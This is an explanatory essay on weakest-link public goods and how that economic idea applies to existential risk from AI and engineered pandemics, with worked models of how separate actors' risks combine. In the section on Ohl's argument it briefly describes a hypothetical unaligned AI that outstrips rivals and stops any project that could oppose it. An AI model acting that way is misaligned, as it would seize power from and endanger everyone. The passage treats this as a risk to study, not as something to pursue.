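# Weakest-link global public goods and the risk from AI and engineered pandemics

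## What is a weakest-link public good?

A weakest-link public good is a good that everyone shares and whose level for all equals the smallest contribution anyone makes. The standard example is a sea wall around a low island. Each landowner builds the stretch along his own shore, and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the concept in the 1980s and drew a hopeful lesson from it, that nobody can shirk without suffering for it himself. Some writers on existential risk (the risk of catastrophes that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects) are less hopeful. They argue that safety from advanced AI and from engineered pandemics is a weakest-link public good, so one lax country, company or group could impose a catastrophe on all the others. The two conclusions start from different assumptions about the contributors, above all about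 how alike they are.

### Public goods and free riding

Economists define a public good by two properties. It is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep anyone else from enjoying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces the first property to Paul Samuelson in 1954 and the second to Richard Musgrave in 1959. National defence has both, but some goods have only one. Fish in the open sea are non-excludable, but a fish that one boat catches is gone for the rest. A film in a half-empty cinema is non-rival, but the cinema can turn people away. Non-excludability also means that nobody can opt out, which matters a good deal for safety. People differ in how much dirt they will tolerate in the air, for example, yet they all breathe the same air. A public good is global when the whole world shares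 it, as with measures that slow climate change.

It is hard to get anyone to pay for such goods. In the encyclopedia's example, Bob and Sally would each value a radio station at 100, and the station costs 150. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If Sally pays alone, she loses 50 and Bob gains 100. If neither pays, both get zero. Bob therefore does better by not paying whatever Sally does (100 instead of 25, or 0 instead of −50), and Sally is in the same position, so neither pays and they don't get a station that both wanted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Enjoying what someone else has paid for, as Bob hopes to do, is called free riding.

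Within a country, the state can overcome the problem through taxes and, for defence, conscription. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, points out in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that there is no world government to do the same with countries. The United Nations cannot tax, and membership is voluntary, so global public goods depend on what states are willing to do.

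### Hirshleifer's island

Bob's and Sally's payments go into one pot, and only the total matters. Economists had usually treated all public goods like this. In 1983 Hirshleifer argued that adding contributions up is only one of several ways they can produce a shared result. His example was an island called Anarchia. Brooks retells the story in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. The island lies low, the sea may rise, and each inhabitant can build a dyke on his own land, but once water gets over the lowest dyke it covers the whole island. In a blog post, *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), the island has four owners, Andy, Babs, Carl and Dawn, and if Carl builds a low dyke, Andy's fields flood however high Andy has built.

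Write x₁, x₂ and so on for what each person contributes and X for the level that everyone gets. Hirshleifer compared three rules:

- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the Berkeley economist Varian uses city walls to illustrate three kinds of public good. In the first, a city has a single wall whose strength depends on the builders' combined effort. In the second, the wall varies in height, and attackers come over at the lowest point. In the third, the city has several walls, one behind another, and only the highest counts.

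Suppose three owners build to heights of 3, 3 and 1. The shared level is then 7 under summation, 1 under the weakest-link rule and 3 under the best-shot rule. The rules also differ in whose further effort is worth anything:

| Rule | Level at heights 3, 3, 1 | If the first owner adds 1 | If the third owner adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Weakest link | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Best shot | 3 | 4 | 3 |

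Under summation, it doesn't matter who does the extra work. Under the weakest-link rule, the first two owners could double the height of their dykes and be no safer, while anything the third owner adds protects all of them because his dyke is the lowest. Once his dyke also reaches 3, no owner can make the island safer alone, and all three must build together.

### Between the minimum and the maximum

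Few real cases follow one of these rules to the letter. A single formula covers the ground between them. Richard Cornes proposed its use for public goods in 1993, and Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, worked out much of its theory. It goes by the name CES, for constant elasticity of substitution:

X = (β₁x₁^ρ + β₂x₂^ρ + … + βₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The β's are positive weights, one for each contributor, and the exponent ρ (any number except zero) governs how far a high contribution can make up for a low one. At ρ = 1 the formula reduces to the plain sum if every weight is 1, and to the average if every weight is 1/n. As ρ falls towards minus infinity X approaches the smallest contribution, and as ρ rises towards plus infinity it approaches the largest. For the dykes of 3, 3 and 1, with weights of one third, the levels are:

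| Exponent ρ | −∞ | −5 | −1 | 1 | 5 | +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared level X | 1 | 1.24 | 1.80 | 2.33 | 2.77 | 3 |

Goods with an exponent below 1 are weaker-link public goods, in which the smallest contributions count most but the others still count. At ρ = −1, one more unit on the low dyke raises the shared level from 1.80 to 2.57. The same unit on one of the high dykes raises it only to 1.89, so the careful owners' efforts help much less but are no longer wasted.

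In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to his original paper, Hirshleifer (1985) gives a simpler way to write the cases between sum and minimum. He ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each rank its own weight. The result is the sum if every weight is 1, and the minimum if the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0. With weights of 1, 0.2 and 0.1, the three dykes would give a level of (1 × 1) + (0.2 × 3) + (0.1 × 3) = 1.9.

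These intermediate cases are common. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, find weaker-link goods and better-shot goods (the corresponding cases in which the largest contributions count most) throughout cooperation between countries, and they give dyke building as one example. The rule for combining contributions has since become a standard part of the theory. Buchholz and Sandler (2021), in *Global Public Goods*, count it among the four properties that define a global public good, along with non-rivalry, non-excludability and how far the benefits spread.

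### Why nobody free rides on the island

The pure weakest-link case changes the incentives that made Bob and Sally's radio station fail. Brooks shows this with a small game from a textbook by Jack and David Hirshleifer. Two players can each contribute at a cost of 1, and each receives a benefit of 2 only if both contribute. When both do, each is 1 ahead. When only one does, he loses 1 and the other player gets nothing. Neither can free ride, because one contribution alone produces no benefit. A player who expects the other to contribute therefore wants to contribute too, since holding back would save him 1 but lose him the benefit of 2.

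A player who expects the other to hold back should also hold back. The game therefore has more than one Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In one equilibrium both players contribute, in another neither does, and in a third each contributes with probability one half.

If dykes can be built to any height, there are infinitely many equilibria. Suppose the owners are identical, and each would choose a height of 3 if his dyke alone set the level of protection for the whole island. If the lowest of the other dykes is at 2, he builds to 2, because any extra height is wasted. If the others have built to 5, he stops at 3, because more protection is not worth the cost to him. Cornes and Hartley prove that, in general, every common height from zero up to the lowest height that any owner would choose for himself is an equilibrium. Every owner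 prefers a higher equilibrium to a lower one, but even at a common height of 1, none of them can do better by acting alone.

Hirshleifer expected people to settle on the best of these equilibria. His 1985 correction concerns the diagram he had used to argue this, in which he had drawn two owners' preferences as curves that belong to a case between summation and weakest link. In the corrected version, each owner's best reply is to match the other's dyke up to the height he himself prefers, and to build no higher. The two best replies therefore coincide at every height up to the lower of the two preferred heights, and Hirshleifer puts the equilibrium at the top of that range. If one owner wants a dyke of 2 and the other a dyke of 4, they both build to 2. The efficient height, which takes both owners' costs and benefits into account, lies somewhere between 2 and 4, so even the best equilibrium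 can leave owners with different preferences with too little protection. Between those two heights, one owner can gain only at the other's expense.

For identical owners there is no such gap, which is central to Hirshleifer's conclusion that under-provision is milder under the weakest-link rule than under summation. Varian summarises the 1983 results as showing that the shortfall under summation grows with the number of contributors, while under the weakest-link rule the efficient level and the level people choose both stay roughly constant. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot, and found this pattern when their subjects moved in turn. Cornes and Hartley acknowledge that other experiments give less support to the idea that people find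 the best equilibrium.

Varian shows that, in theory, only the best equilibrium remains if owners build one after another and each can see what the earlier ones built. The first owner has no reason to start low, because he knows the next will match him, up to the height the next one wants. When all the owners build at once, none can be sure that the others will match him.

Cornes and Hartley add a theoretical worry. Their weaker-link games have just one equilibrium unless the rule is exactly the minimum, so they asked which equilibrium it approaches as the rule gets closer to the minimum. If the players are identical and keep some of their income for private use, it does not approach the best one. Suppose each player divides an income of 12 between private spending and his dyke, and his welfare is his private spending multiplied by the shared height. In the best equilibrium under the exact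 minimum, everyone builds to 6 and has a welfare of 36. Under a rule that is almost the minimum, two players build to about 4, three to about 3, and eleven to about 1, which gives each of the eleven a welfare of about 11.

The reason is that one owner's choice has less effect on the shared level of protection under the smoothed rule. When all the dykes are equal and the minimum rule holds exactly, an owner who lowers his dyke by an inch lowers everyone's protection by an inch, including his own. Under the smoothed rule with n owners, his inch changes the shared level by only about 1/n of an inch, but he still bears the whole cost of building it, which is the same problem as under summation. Hirshleifer's optimism therefore depends on the minimum rule holding exactly, and Arce and Sandler's examples suggest that it often holds only roughly.

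Brooks makes the more basic objection that the island is not an example of a weakest-link good at all. An owner who distrusts his neighbour can build a dyke all the way round his own land, including the inland side, and stay dry even if the neighbour builds nothing. This costs more. On a square island divided into two equal halves, he has to fortify three side-lengths instead of two. If both owners do this, with the second using the first one's inland wall, they pay for five side-lengths between them, where a joint dyke round the coast would need four. But they no longer have to share the same level of protection. Brooks finds similar escapes in other textbook examples, such as the convoy, which is said to move at the speed of its slowest ship. Wartime convoys left ships with engine trouble behind, and the *Queen Mary* made most of the crossing alone because she was too fast for the U-boats.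 The mathematics still holds, but on Brooks's argument the weakest link determines everyone's protection only where nobody can buy protection separately.

### Varian's model of reliability

Varian moved the idea from islands to computer systems, where a team of programmers and administrators share the consequences if the system fails. Reliability is a public good for them, and the model puts it in terms of probability, which makes it a closer relative of arguments about catastrophe than a dyke of fixed height. Each person i chooses an effort xᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit. F combines the efforts by one of the three rules, P(F) is the probability that the system works, and a working system is worth vᵢ to person i. His expected payoff is

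vᵢ · P(F) − cᵢxᵢ

Each person works until a little more reliability is no longer worth the effort to him. Under summation, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost therefore determines how reliable the system is, and everyone else free rides on him. Under the weakest-link rule, the person with the lowest ratio determines it, even if the team reaches the best equilibrium.

This example shows how much the outcome depends on differences between people. Suppose three people each value a working system at 1, and its reliability is P = 1 − e^(−F), so that the first efforts do the most good and reliability never quite reaches certainty. A person whose effort determines the system's reliability then stops at 1 − c, where c is that person's unit cost of effort. The table compares two teams with the same average cost. It shows the reliability each team reaches and the reliability that would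 be best for its three members taken together. In the weakest-link case, the reliability reached is that of the best equilibrium.

| | Equal costs (0.2 each) | Unequal costs (0.1, 0.1, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Summation: reached | 80% | 90% |
| Summation: best for all | 93% | 97% |
| Weakest link: reached | 80% | 80% → 60% |
| Weakest link: best for all | 80% | 80% |

The arrow marks the drop from the equal team's 80% to the unequal team's 60%. With equal costs, Hirshleifer's conclusion holds. The weakest-link team loses nothing by acting separately, while the summation team falls 13 points short. With unequal costs, the weakest-link team has the larger shortfall. Under summation, the two people with low costs bring the system to within 7 points of the best figure. Under the weakest-link rule, the third person stops at 60% and the others have no reason to go beyond him, so the team falls 20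 points short.

Varian shows that if people differ in their costs of taking care, adding more of them makes a summation system more reliable. It makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very high cost. If costs in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, reliability averages 75% with one person. With four people it averages 90% under summation and 60% under the weakest-link rule, and with nine people it averages 95% and 55%. If people are identical, the size of the group doesn't affect a weakest-link system's reliability.

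### Barrett's classes of global public goods

Barrett (2007) applied the distinction to relations between states and organised his book *Why Cooperate?* around it. His "single best efforts" are goods that one country can supply for all, and correspond to Hirshleifer's best shot. Anomaly (2009), in a review of the book, gives the example of a missile system that could divert an asteroid. "Aggregate efforts" follow the summation rule. Climate change mitigation is the usual example, and Anomaly notes that it could succeed without Monaco or Montenegro, whose emissions are too small to matter.

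Polio eradication is a weakest-link good in Barrett's sense because a disease is gone only when it is gone everywhere, as with smallpox. A small country where the virus still circulates can undo the work of large ones. Barrett's 2006 chapter also calls eradication a binary good, since the world either has it or does not. A country that nearly clears the virus has greatly improved its own people's health but has not yet supplied the global good.

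Barrett has a further class, mutual restraint, for things that states agree *not* to do. One example is a worldwide ban on reproductive cloning, which he discusses. Such a ban can also be a weakest-link good. If each country scores 1 for abstaining and 0 for not abstaining, the world is free of the practice only when the minimum score is 1. But the incentives can be quite unlike those on Anarchia, where a landowner who neglects his dyke saves some labour but floods his own fields. A state that breaks a ban may get something it wants, and it may not expect to share the harm.

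## Why might the least careful actor set the risk for everyone?

If a worldwide ban covers something that could start a global catastrophe, a single country that breaks it endangers every other country. Jeff Ohl applied this idea to AI and engineered pandemics in *International cooperation as a tool to reduce two existential risks*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 19 April 2021. He wanted the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good, to put more effort into international cooperation. He also warned that he had no formal training in economics, international relations or philosophy.

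Ohl uses the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimates of the two risks. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. He attributed most of that risk to unaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what people want), at about 10%, and engineered pandemics, at about 3.3%.

### Ohl's argument

Ohl expects less sophisticated and less well-funded groups to become able to make lethal, fast-spreading diseases. He notes that scientists can already build viruses like smallpox from scratch. An engineered disease released in one country could easily spread to all the others, unless the world becomes much better at responding, for example with home tests for any possible virus. He concludes that safety from engineered pandemics is a weakest-link good.

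In his argument about AI, he considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he supposes that such a system might improve so fast that it outstrips every rival and then stops any project that could oppose it. Because a single unaligned system of this kind would be enough, he thinks the country or group least concerned with safety may be the most likely to harm everyone else. A safer project elsewhere would come too late to help.

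In a footnote he concedes that, by the same reasoning, a well-aligned system that came first could stop the dangerous ones. The argument about AI is therefore about whichever project finishes first. That will be the least careful project only if cutting corners gets it there sooner, or if the careful projects hold back.

Ohl compares AGI and engineered pandemics to Bostrom's thought experiment in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He adds that both are, fortunately, much harder to make.

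He concludes that international governance deserves at least as high a priority as technical research on AI safety until cooperation is strong. One laboratory's safety research may be useless if a race leads a rival to cut corners and build unaligned AI. He estimates that better cooperation alone could prevent at least 1 in 20 of the existential catastrophes that AI and engineered pandemics would otherwise cause. On Ord's figures, that would lower the risk over the century by about two thirds of a percentage point (one twentieth of 13.3%). He says the estimate is intuitive, but supports it with his view that earlier arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union would probably have prevented about 1 in 10 of the incidents that almost led to nuclear war. He is about 60% confident that better cooperation could remove a significant share of the danger.

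Ohl acknowledges that he might be wrong, since governments may cooperate without further advocacy, as countries have done against a common enemy in war. He thinks such cooperation is more likely on pandemics than on AI, because every country would lose from a pandemic, whereas a government might hope that AI will give it an advantage. He also acknowledges that even the richest states may be unable to monitor small groups closely enough, or may manage it only by seriously invading people's privacy.

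He also doubts whether he has chosen the right rule. If one project is sure to reach AGI first, AI safety is closer to a best-shot good, and the sensible course is to make that project as safe as possible. Safety from pandemics would also be a best-shot good if somebody could invent a device that made a vaccine for any virus within seconds of detecting it. One of his questions for further research is which rule best fits each of the largest existential risks.

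### Harack's and Leigh's versions

Ben Harack had made a shorter version of the argument in July 2016, in Vision of Earth's *Cooperate or perish*. He sorts existential risks into Hirshleifer's three classes by how much cooperation it takes to avoid them. Avoiding a weakest-link risk requires every country to take part. His example is research on biological weapons. Every country would have to outlaw the dangerous kinds, because one that refused would endanger all the others. Harack thinks AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) may each bring risks of this sort.

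Harack's proposal for dealing with them, however, calls for the participation of "every major player", which is much easier to get than the participation of all two hundred or so countries. Whether the major players would be enough depends on who can cause the catastrophe. If only five countries can do the dangerous research, carelessness in the rest does no harm.

The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026) is the text of a lecture that Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian government, gave at the University of Tasmania on 21 May 2026. Leigh singles out the same two dangers and calls the survival of the species a global public good, but he does not use the idea of a weakest link. In his model, the probability of extinction depends on two quantities:

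Probability of extinction = f(A, D)

The probability of a catastrophe rises with the stock of dangerous capability and falls with the stock of defensive capacity. More powerful AI models and cheaper DNA synthesis add to dangerous capability, while alignment research, disease surveillance and flexible vaccine platforms add to defensive capacity. Any country that restrains dangerous capability or builds up defensive capacity makes every country safer. But it pays for this out of its own budget, so each government has reason to hope that others will pay for safer laboratories and better AI safeguards.

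Leigh's worry is therefore free riding, the problem that kept Bob and Sally from getting their radio station. Free riding fits poorly with a strict weakest-link rule, because a careful country's extra effort would then make nobody safer, leaving other countries no benefit to free ride on.

Ohl relies on both ideas. To explain why countries supply too few global public goods, he imagines that each country gains $10 billion by polluting and makes every other country $5 billion worse off. If 192 other countries pollute, a country ends up $950 billion worse off than in a clean world if it joins them and $960 billion worse off if it abstains, so every country pollutes. The damage is the sum of what all the polluters do, and no single country determines it. Safety from catastrophe may be more like the dykes or the pollution, depending on how the risks from separate actors combine.

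### The premises

None of these writers sets the argument out step by step. In its strong form, in which the least careful actor determines the risk for everyone, it needs four premises:

1. The harm reaches everyone, wherever it starts.
2. One actor can cause it alone.
3. The care that other actors take cannot offset it.
4. Actors differ widely in how careful they are.

Some possible catastrophes don't meet all of these conditions. An epidemic that died out at the border would harm only the country where it began. If a weapon took ten countries to build, any one of them could block it. Ohl's instant vaccine would let careful countries protect themselves, and everyone else, from a careless one. If all actors were equally careful, the risk would depend on their shared standard of care and on how many of them there were.

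If all four premises are true, though, a careless actor can cause a catastrophe however careful the others are. That actor does not necessarily determine how large the risk is, because each careful actor could also cause a catastrophe alone, the harm would reach everyone, and nobody else's care could offset it. Each careful actor poses only a small risk, but there may be many of them, and their risks could add up.

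### How separate risks combine

Engineers ran into the same problem during the Second World War. According to MacTutor's *A brief history of reliability*, Germany's first ten V-1 missiles all blew up on the launching pad or fell short into the English Channel, even though their builders had worked carefully and tried to use high-quality parts. The team called in the mathematician Robert Lusser, who derived a rule for systems that work only if every component works. If the components fail independently, the system's reliability is the product of their reliabilities. Such a machine with 100 parts, each 99% reliable, works only 37% of the time. It fails so often because it has so many parts, and since none of them is especially weak, there is no weakest link to repair.

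If any one of n actors can cause a global catastrophe, the world is in the position of that machine. Let pᵢ be the probability that actor i causes a catastrophe in a given year, and suppose that accidents are independent, so that one actor's accident makes another's neither more nor less likely. The world gets through the year only if every actor does, and the probability of that is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ). The yearly risk to the world is therefore

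P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Under the strict weakest-link rule, the world would be as safe as its least careful actor, and P would equal the largest pᵢ. P is actually higher whenever more than one actor runs a risk, unless one of them is certain to cause a catastrophe.

Another way to write the formula uses hazards. An actor's hazard is the rate at which its conduct produces catastrophes, and is equal to hᵢ = −ln(1 − pᵢ), where ln is the natural logarithm. For small risks it is almost the same number as the yearly probability. A risk of 0.1% corresponds to a hazard of 0.0010, for example, and a risk of 5% to a hazard of 0.0513. If the hazards stay constant, the probability of a catastrophe within T years is

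P(T) = 1 − e^(−T(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ))

When accidents are independent, the overall risk depends only on the total of the individual hazards, so removing a given amount of hazard does the same good whoever removes it. Safety is then a summation good, and each actor contributes the amount of hazard it removes.

Readers of the forum post *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons* debated a version of this point without the mathematics. One argued that the shared resource is risky behaviour, because society will accept only so much of it and whatever one person takes leaves less for everyone else. Another replied that the resource is existence, which one person can enjoy without reducing anyone else's share. Both can be right, since survival is non-rival even though people compete for the room to take risks. If the world were willing to accept a risk of about 1% a year, ten actors could each run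 a 0.1% risk, but a single actor running a 5% risk would take five times the whole allowance.

### Ten actors

Suppose ten actors do equal amounts of dangerous work. Nine each run a risk of 0.1% a year, and the tenth runs a risk of 5%. The world's risk is then 1 − (0.999⁹ × 0.95), or 5.85% a year, which comes to 70.1% over 20 years. The table compares this with two improvements. In one, the nine careful actors become perfectly safe, and in the other, the tenth cuts its risk to 0.1%. The last column shows what the yearly risk would be if the strict weakest-link rule held.

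| | Yearly risk | Risk over 20 years | Average wait for a catastrophe | Yearly risk under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0.1%, one at 5% | 5.85% | 70.1% | 17 years | 5% |
| Nine perfectly safe, one at 5% | 5.00% | 64.2% | 20 years | 5% |
| All ten at 0.1% | 1.00% | 18.1% | 100 years | 0.1% |

The careless actor accounts for 85% of the total hazard, so the advice to focus on the weakest link is roughly right in this case. If the other nine actors became perfectly safe, which might be enormously expensive, the 20-year risk would fall by 6 percentage points. It would fall by 52 points if the careless actor merely matched the others' current level of safety.

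The strict rule is much less accurate once the tenth actor has improved. It gives a yearly risk of 0.1%, a tenth of the true figure. The remaining risk over 20 years is 18.1%, and all ten actors contribute equally to it.

A given reduction in hazard lowers the total equally, whichever actor makes it. If the nine became perfectly safe, they would remove 0.009 from the total hazard, the same amount the tenth would remove by going from 5% to about 4.1%. The tenth is still the best place to start because it has so much hazard to remove, and presumably because a careless actor has not yet taken the easiest precautions.

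### A thousand actors

The same careless actor accounts for a smaller share of the total hazard when there are many other actors. Suppose there are 1,000 others, each with a 0.1% risk a year. Their hazards add up to about 1.0 and the careless actor's is still about 0.05, so it supplies only about 4.9% of the total. The world's risk is 65.1% a year. Reducing the careless actor's risk to 0.1% would lower that to 63.3%, whereas halving the risks of the thousand careful actors would lower it to 42.4%. If everyone's risk were a hundred times smaller, the careless actor would still supply just under 5% of the hazard.

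In general, the least careful actor accounts for more than half of the risk only if its hazard is greater than the hazards of all the others combined. An actor at 5% adds about as much risk as 51 actors at 0.1%. Alongside 200 such actors, roughly the number of countries in the world, it would account for about a fifth of the total. Its share therefore depends on how reckless it is compared with the others, how many others there are, and, in practice, how much dangerous work each of them can do.

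These results assume that accidents are independent, but real accidents may share a cause, as when several laboratories use the same faulty equipment. Without independence, we can only use the yearly probabilities to place the world's risk between the largest individual risk and the sum of them all. That range is 5% to 5.9% for the ten actors, but 5% to 100% for the careless actor and its thousand neighbours.

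The strict weakest-link rule gives the lowest value in the range. For it to hold exactly, the careful actors could have accidents only in years when the careless one also had one. It would be strange for accidents to line up like that, but the rule is more plausible when an attacker chooses where to strike.

### Attackers who choose the weakest defence

In Varian's example of a city wall that varies in height, the attackers look for the lowest point. Suppose ten laboratories hold the same dangerous pathogen, and a thief has a 2% chance of stealing it at each of nine of them and a 40% chance at the tenth. A thief who picks a laboratory at random succeeds 5.8% of the time. A thief who knows how good the defences are goes to the tenth laboratory and succeeds 40% of the time. If the other nine halve their figure to 1%, the random thief's chance drops to 4.9%, but the well-informed thief's chance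 stays at 40%. His chance of success always equals the highest of the ten, as under the weakest-link rule.

The tenth laboratory also can't lower the thief's chance below 2% by itself. If it improves to 1% while the other nine remain at 2%, he goes to one of the nine instead. Similarly, raising one of the island's dykes above the rest gives no further protection, because the water comes in elsewhere.

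The strict rule applies here because the thief makes one attempt, knows which defence is weakest and can get what he wants there. If he could try all ten laboratories in turn without getting caught, his chance of success would be 1 − (0.98⁹ × 0.6), or 50%. Security at the nine careful laboratories would then affect the risk too, because each would give him another opportunity.

### Actors who are almost certain to cause a catastrophe

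The rule is also nearly exact, even for independent accidents, when one actor is almost certain to cause an accident. If the tenth actor in the earlier example had a 99% risk each year, the world's risk would be 99.01%. If the other nine eliminated their risk entirely, the world's risk would fall only to 99%.

A long enough period has a similar effect. An actor that runs a 5% risk each year, and never improves, has a 99.4% chance of causing a catastrophe within a century. If the other nine become perfectly safe, the world's risk over that century falls only from 99.8% to 99.4%. They still gain something, because the average wait for a catastrophe increases from 17 years to 20, and three more years might be enough to deal with the tenth actor.

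Bostrom's home-made nuclear weapon is an example of the least careful actor setting the risk for everyone. If billions of people could each make one, somebody would almost certainly use it, even if everyone else showed restraint. Harack's example of biological weapons research comes close to the strict weakest-link rule only if a country that pursues it is very likely to cause a catastrophe. If the probability is low, the risks from different countries add up, so the number of countries doing the research matters too.

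### The free driver

Martin Weitzman, an environmental economist at Harvard, used the term "free driver", the reverse of a free rider, for an actor who alone supplies too much of something harmful to others. A free driver can act cheaply, and the others cannot easily undo what it does.

Weitzman was thinking of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It might be so much cheaper than cutting emissions that a single country could do it. Suppose three countries want to cool the planet by 0.5, 1 and 2 degrees respectively, and the third country cools it by 2 degrees. The other two now have more cooling than they wanted, so they have no reason to add any, and they cannot remove what the third has supplied.

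The level for everyone is therefore the largest amount that anyone wants. Mathematically this is the best-shot rule, except that the largest contribution is too much for most of the people it affects. It is also the weakest-link rule stated in terms of risk instead of care, because the actor who takes the least care takes the most risk. The lowest dyke sets the level of care for everyone, just as the country most eager to use geoengineering sets the level of danger.

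Like Weitzman's country, the careless actor in the argument about catastrophe exposes others to a danger they had no say in. But the two countries that wanted less cooling add nothing to the third country's 2 degrees, whereas nine careful actors add their own accident risks to the tenth's. The motives also differ. Weitzman's country wants the cooling itself, while a careless laboratory wants to save time and money by taking fewer precautions. It does not want a leak, but most of the people a leak would harm live elsewhere.

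## Why would one actor take less care than the others?

The most familiar careless actor is a laboratory that skips precautions to save money. Others can't afford the precautions or lack trained staff, and some sincerely believe their work is safe. A few may want a catastrophe. The danger to everyone else can be the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Money and training help an actor that lacks means, while one that profits from carelessness needs a reason to stop, such as a fine. Evidence may persuade an actor that has misjudged the risk. None of these remedies works on someone who wants to do harm, and training in better laboratory technique would make that person more dangerous.

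### Lack of means

In Varian's model of reliability, if everyone values a working system equally, the person with the highest cost of effort determines its reliability under the weakest-link rule. A poor country with few trained biologists may be in that position. The others then have a selfish reason to help. In the earlier example, with unit costs of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, reliability was 60%. Suppose the two low-cost members together pay a quarter of the third's costs. His unit cost falls to 0.3, so he increases his effort until reliability reaches 70%. Even after paying the subsidy and matching his extra effort, each of the two has a net benefit of 0.52 instead of 0.51.

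Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, study a version in which players don't know each other's costs. They find that everyone benefits when even one player's costs tend to be lower. Sharing technology can bring large gains, but in some of their examples it achieves nothing.

Governments don't always help the weakest link, even when they would benefit from doing so. According to Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication*, the benefits of eradicating smallpox were about 90 times the costs. Yet in the first seven years of the campaign, all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. A proposal at the World Health Organization to spend $50,000 on each country that needed a programme passed by only two votes. Helping the weakest link is itself a summation good, so each rich country has a reason to let others pay.

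### Gain from cutting care

An actor that can afford precautions may still profit from skipping them. If it considers only its own interests, it cuts care when

G > Δp × L(own)

where G is its gain, Δp is the probability of catastrophe that it adds, and L(own) is what it would lose in a catastrophe. If nobody else shares in the gain, the world as a whole benefits only when G is also greater than Δp × L(world), the expected loss to everyone.

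Suppose a country can gain $2 billion by taking less care, and that this raises the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The catastrophe would cost the country $1 trillion and the world, including that country, $20 trillion. The country's own expected cost is $1 billion, so it still expects to gain $1 billion overall. The world's expected cost is $20 billion, ten times the country's initial gain. Taking less care would no longer benefit the country if its own loss from a catastrophe were more than $2 trillion, or if it faced a certain fine of more than $1 billion.

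This gap between private and shared losses can make a safety improvement harmful. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this the "dangerous valley" problem. A developer won't release an AI system that is very likely to cause a disaster, because the developer would suffer too. If the system becomes somewhat safer, the developer may decide that releasing it is worth the risk, even though it isn't for society.

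With the same figures as before, a developer that stands to earn $2 billion releases its system once the risk is below 0.2%. If those earnings are the only benefit, society would want it to wait until the risk is below 0.01%. Safety work that lowers the risk from 0.5% to 0.1% therefore leads the developer to release a system it would otherwise have withheld. The world's risk from that system rises from zero to 0.1%.

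When many actors face the same temptation, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the world has twenty countries like the one above, and each would bear $1 trillion of the $20 trillion loss. Each careless country gains $2 billion and costs every country, including itself, about $1 billion in expected losses. The table shows one country's approximate payoff in billions of dollars.

| Other countries that cut care | It takes care | It cuts care |
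|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +1 |
| Ten | −10 | −9 |
| All nineteen | −19 | −18 |

Each country is $1 billion better off if it takes less care, whatever the others do. So all twenty take less care, and each ends up about $18 billion worse off than if none had.

The harm still follows the weakest-link rule in that a single catastrophe is enough to ruin everyone. But on Anarchia, an owner who neglects his dyke is worse off for it, and a second low dyke does no further damage. Here, each country gains from its own carelessness and adds another chance of disaster. Each weighs its $2 billion against only the risk it creates itself, but when all twenty reason this way, each bears the risks that all of them create. So Hirshleifer's conclusion that people will only mildly under-provide a weakest-link good does not apply here.

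His conclusion would still hold in this example if the world's risk were only as high as the riskiest country's. The added risk would then stay at 0.1% however many countries cut care, and together they would gain $40 billion for an expected loss of $20 billion. But even under that rule, the dilemma returns if cutting care brings in money only by taking customers from more careful rivals. Each country still cuts care, either to win customers or to avoid losing them. Once they all have, no country has gained customers and they all face a higher risk.

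Barrett shows that disease eradication can fail for a similar reason, although it does follow the minimum rule. To eliminate a disease, a country has to vaccinate a fraction 1 − 1/R₀ of its people, where R₀ is the number of people one case would infect in a population without immunity. For polio, R₀ is about 6, so the fraction is about 83%.

Suppose every country but one has reached this threshold. If the last country reaches it too, the whole world can stop vaccinating, but the last country considers only its own savings. It also imports fewer infections because the others have succeeded, so it has less reason to reach the threshold itself. (On Anarchia, by contrast, higher dykes elsewhere encourage an owner to raise his own.) Although the countries in Barrett's model are identical, he finds cases in which eradication is worth the cost to the world but fails unless an international body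 can enforce it.

An actor may take less care to avoid losing a war, as well as to save or make money. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of a government at war that accepts a 10% chance of human extinction to avoid a 99% chance of defeat. If those are the only two bad outcomes, the choice makes sense for a government that considers extinction less than about ten times as bad as losing.

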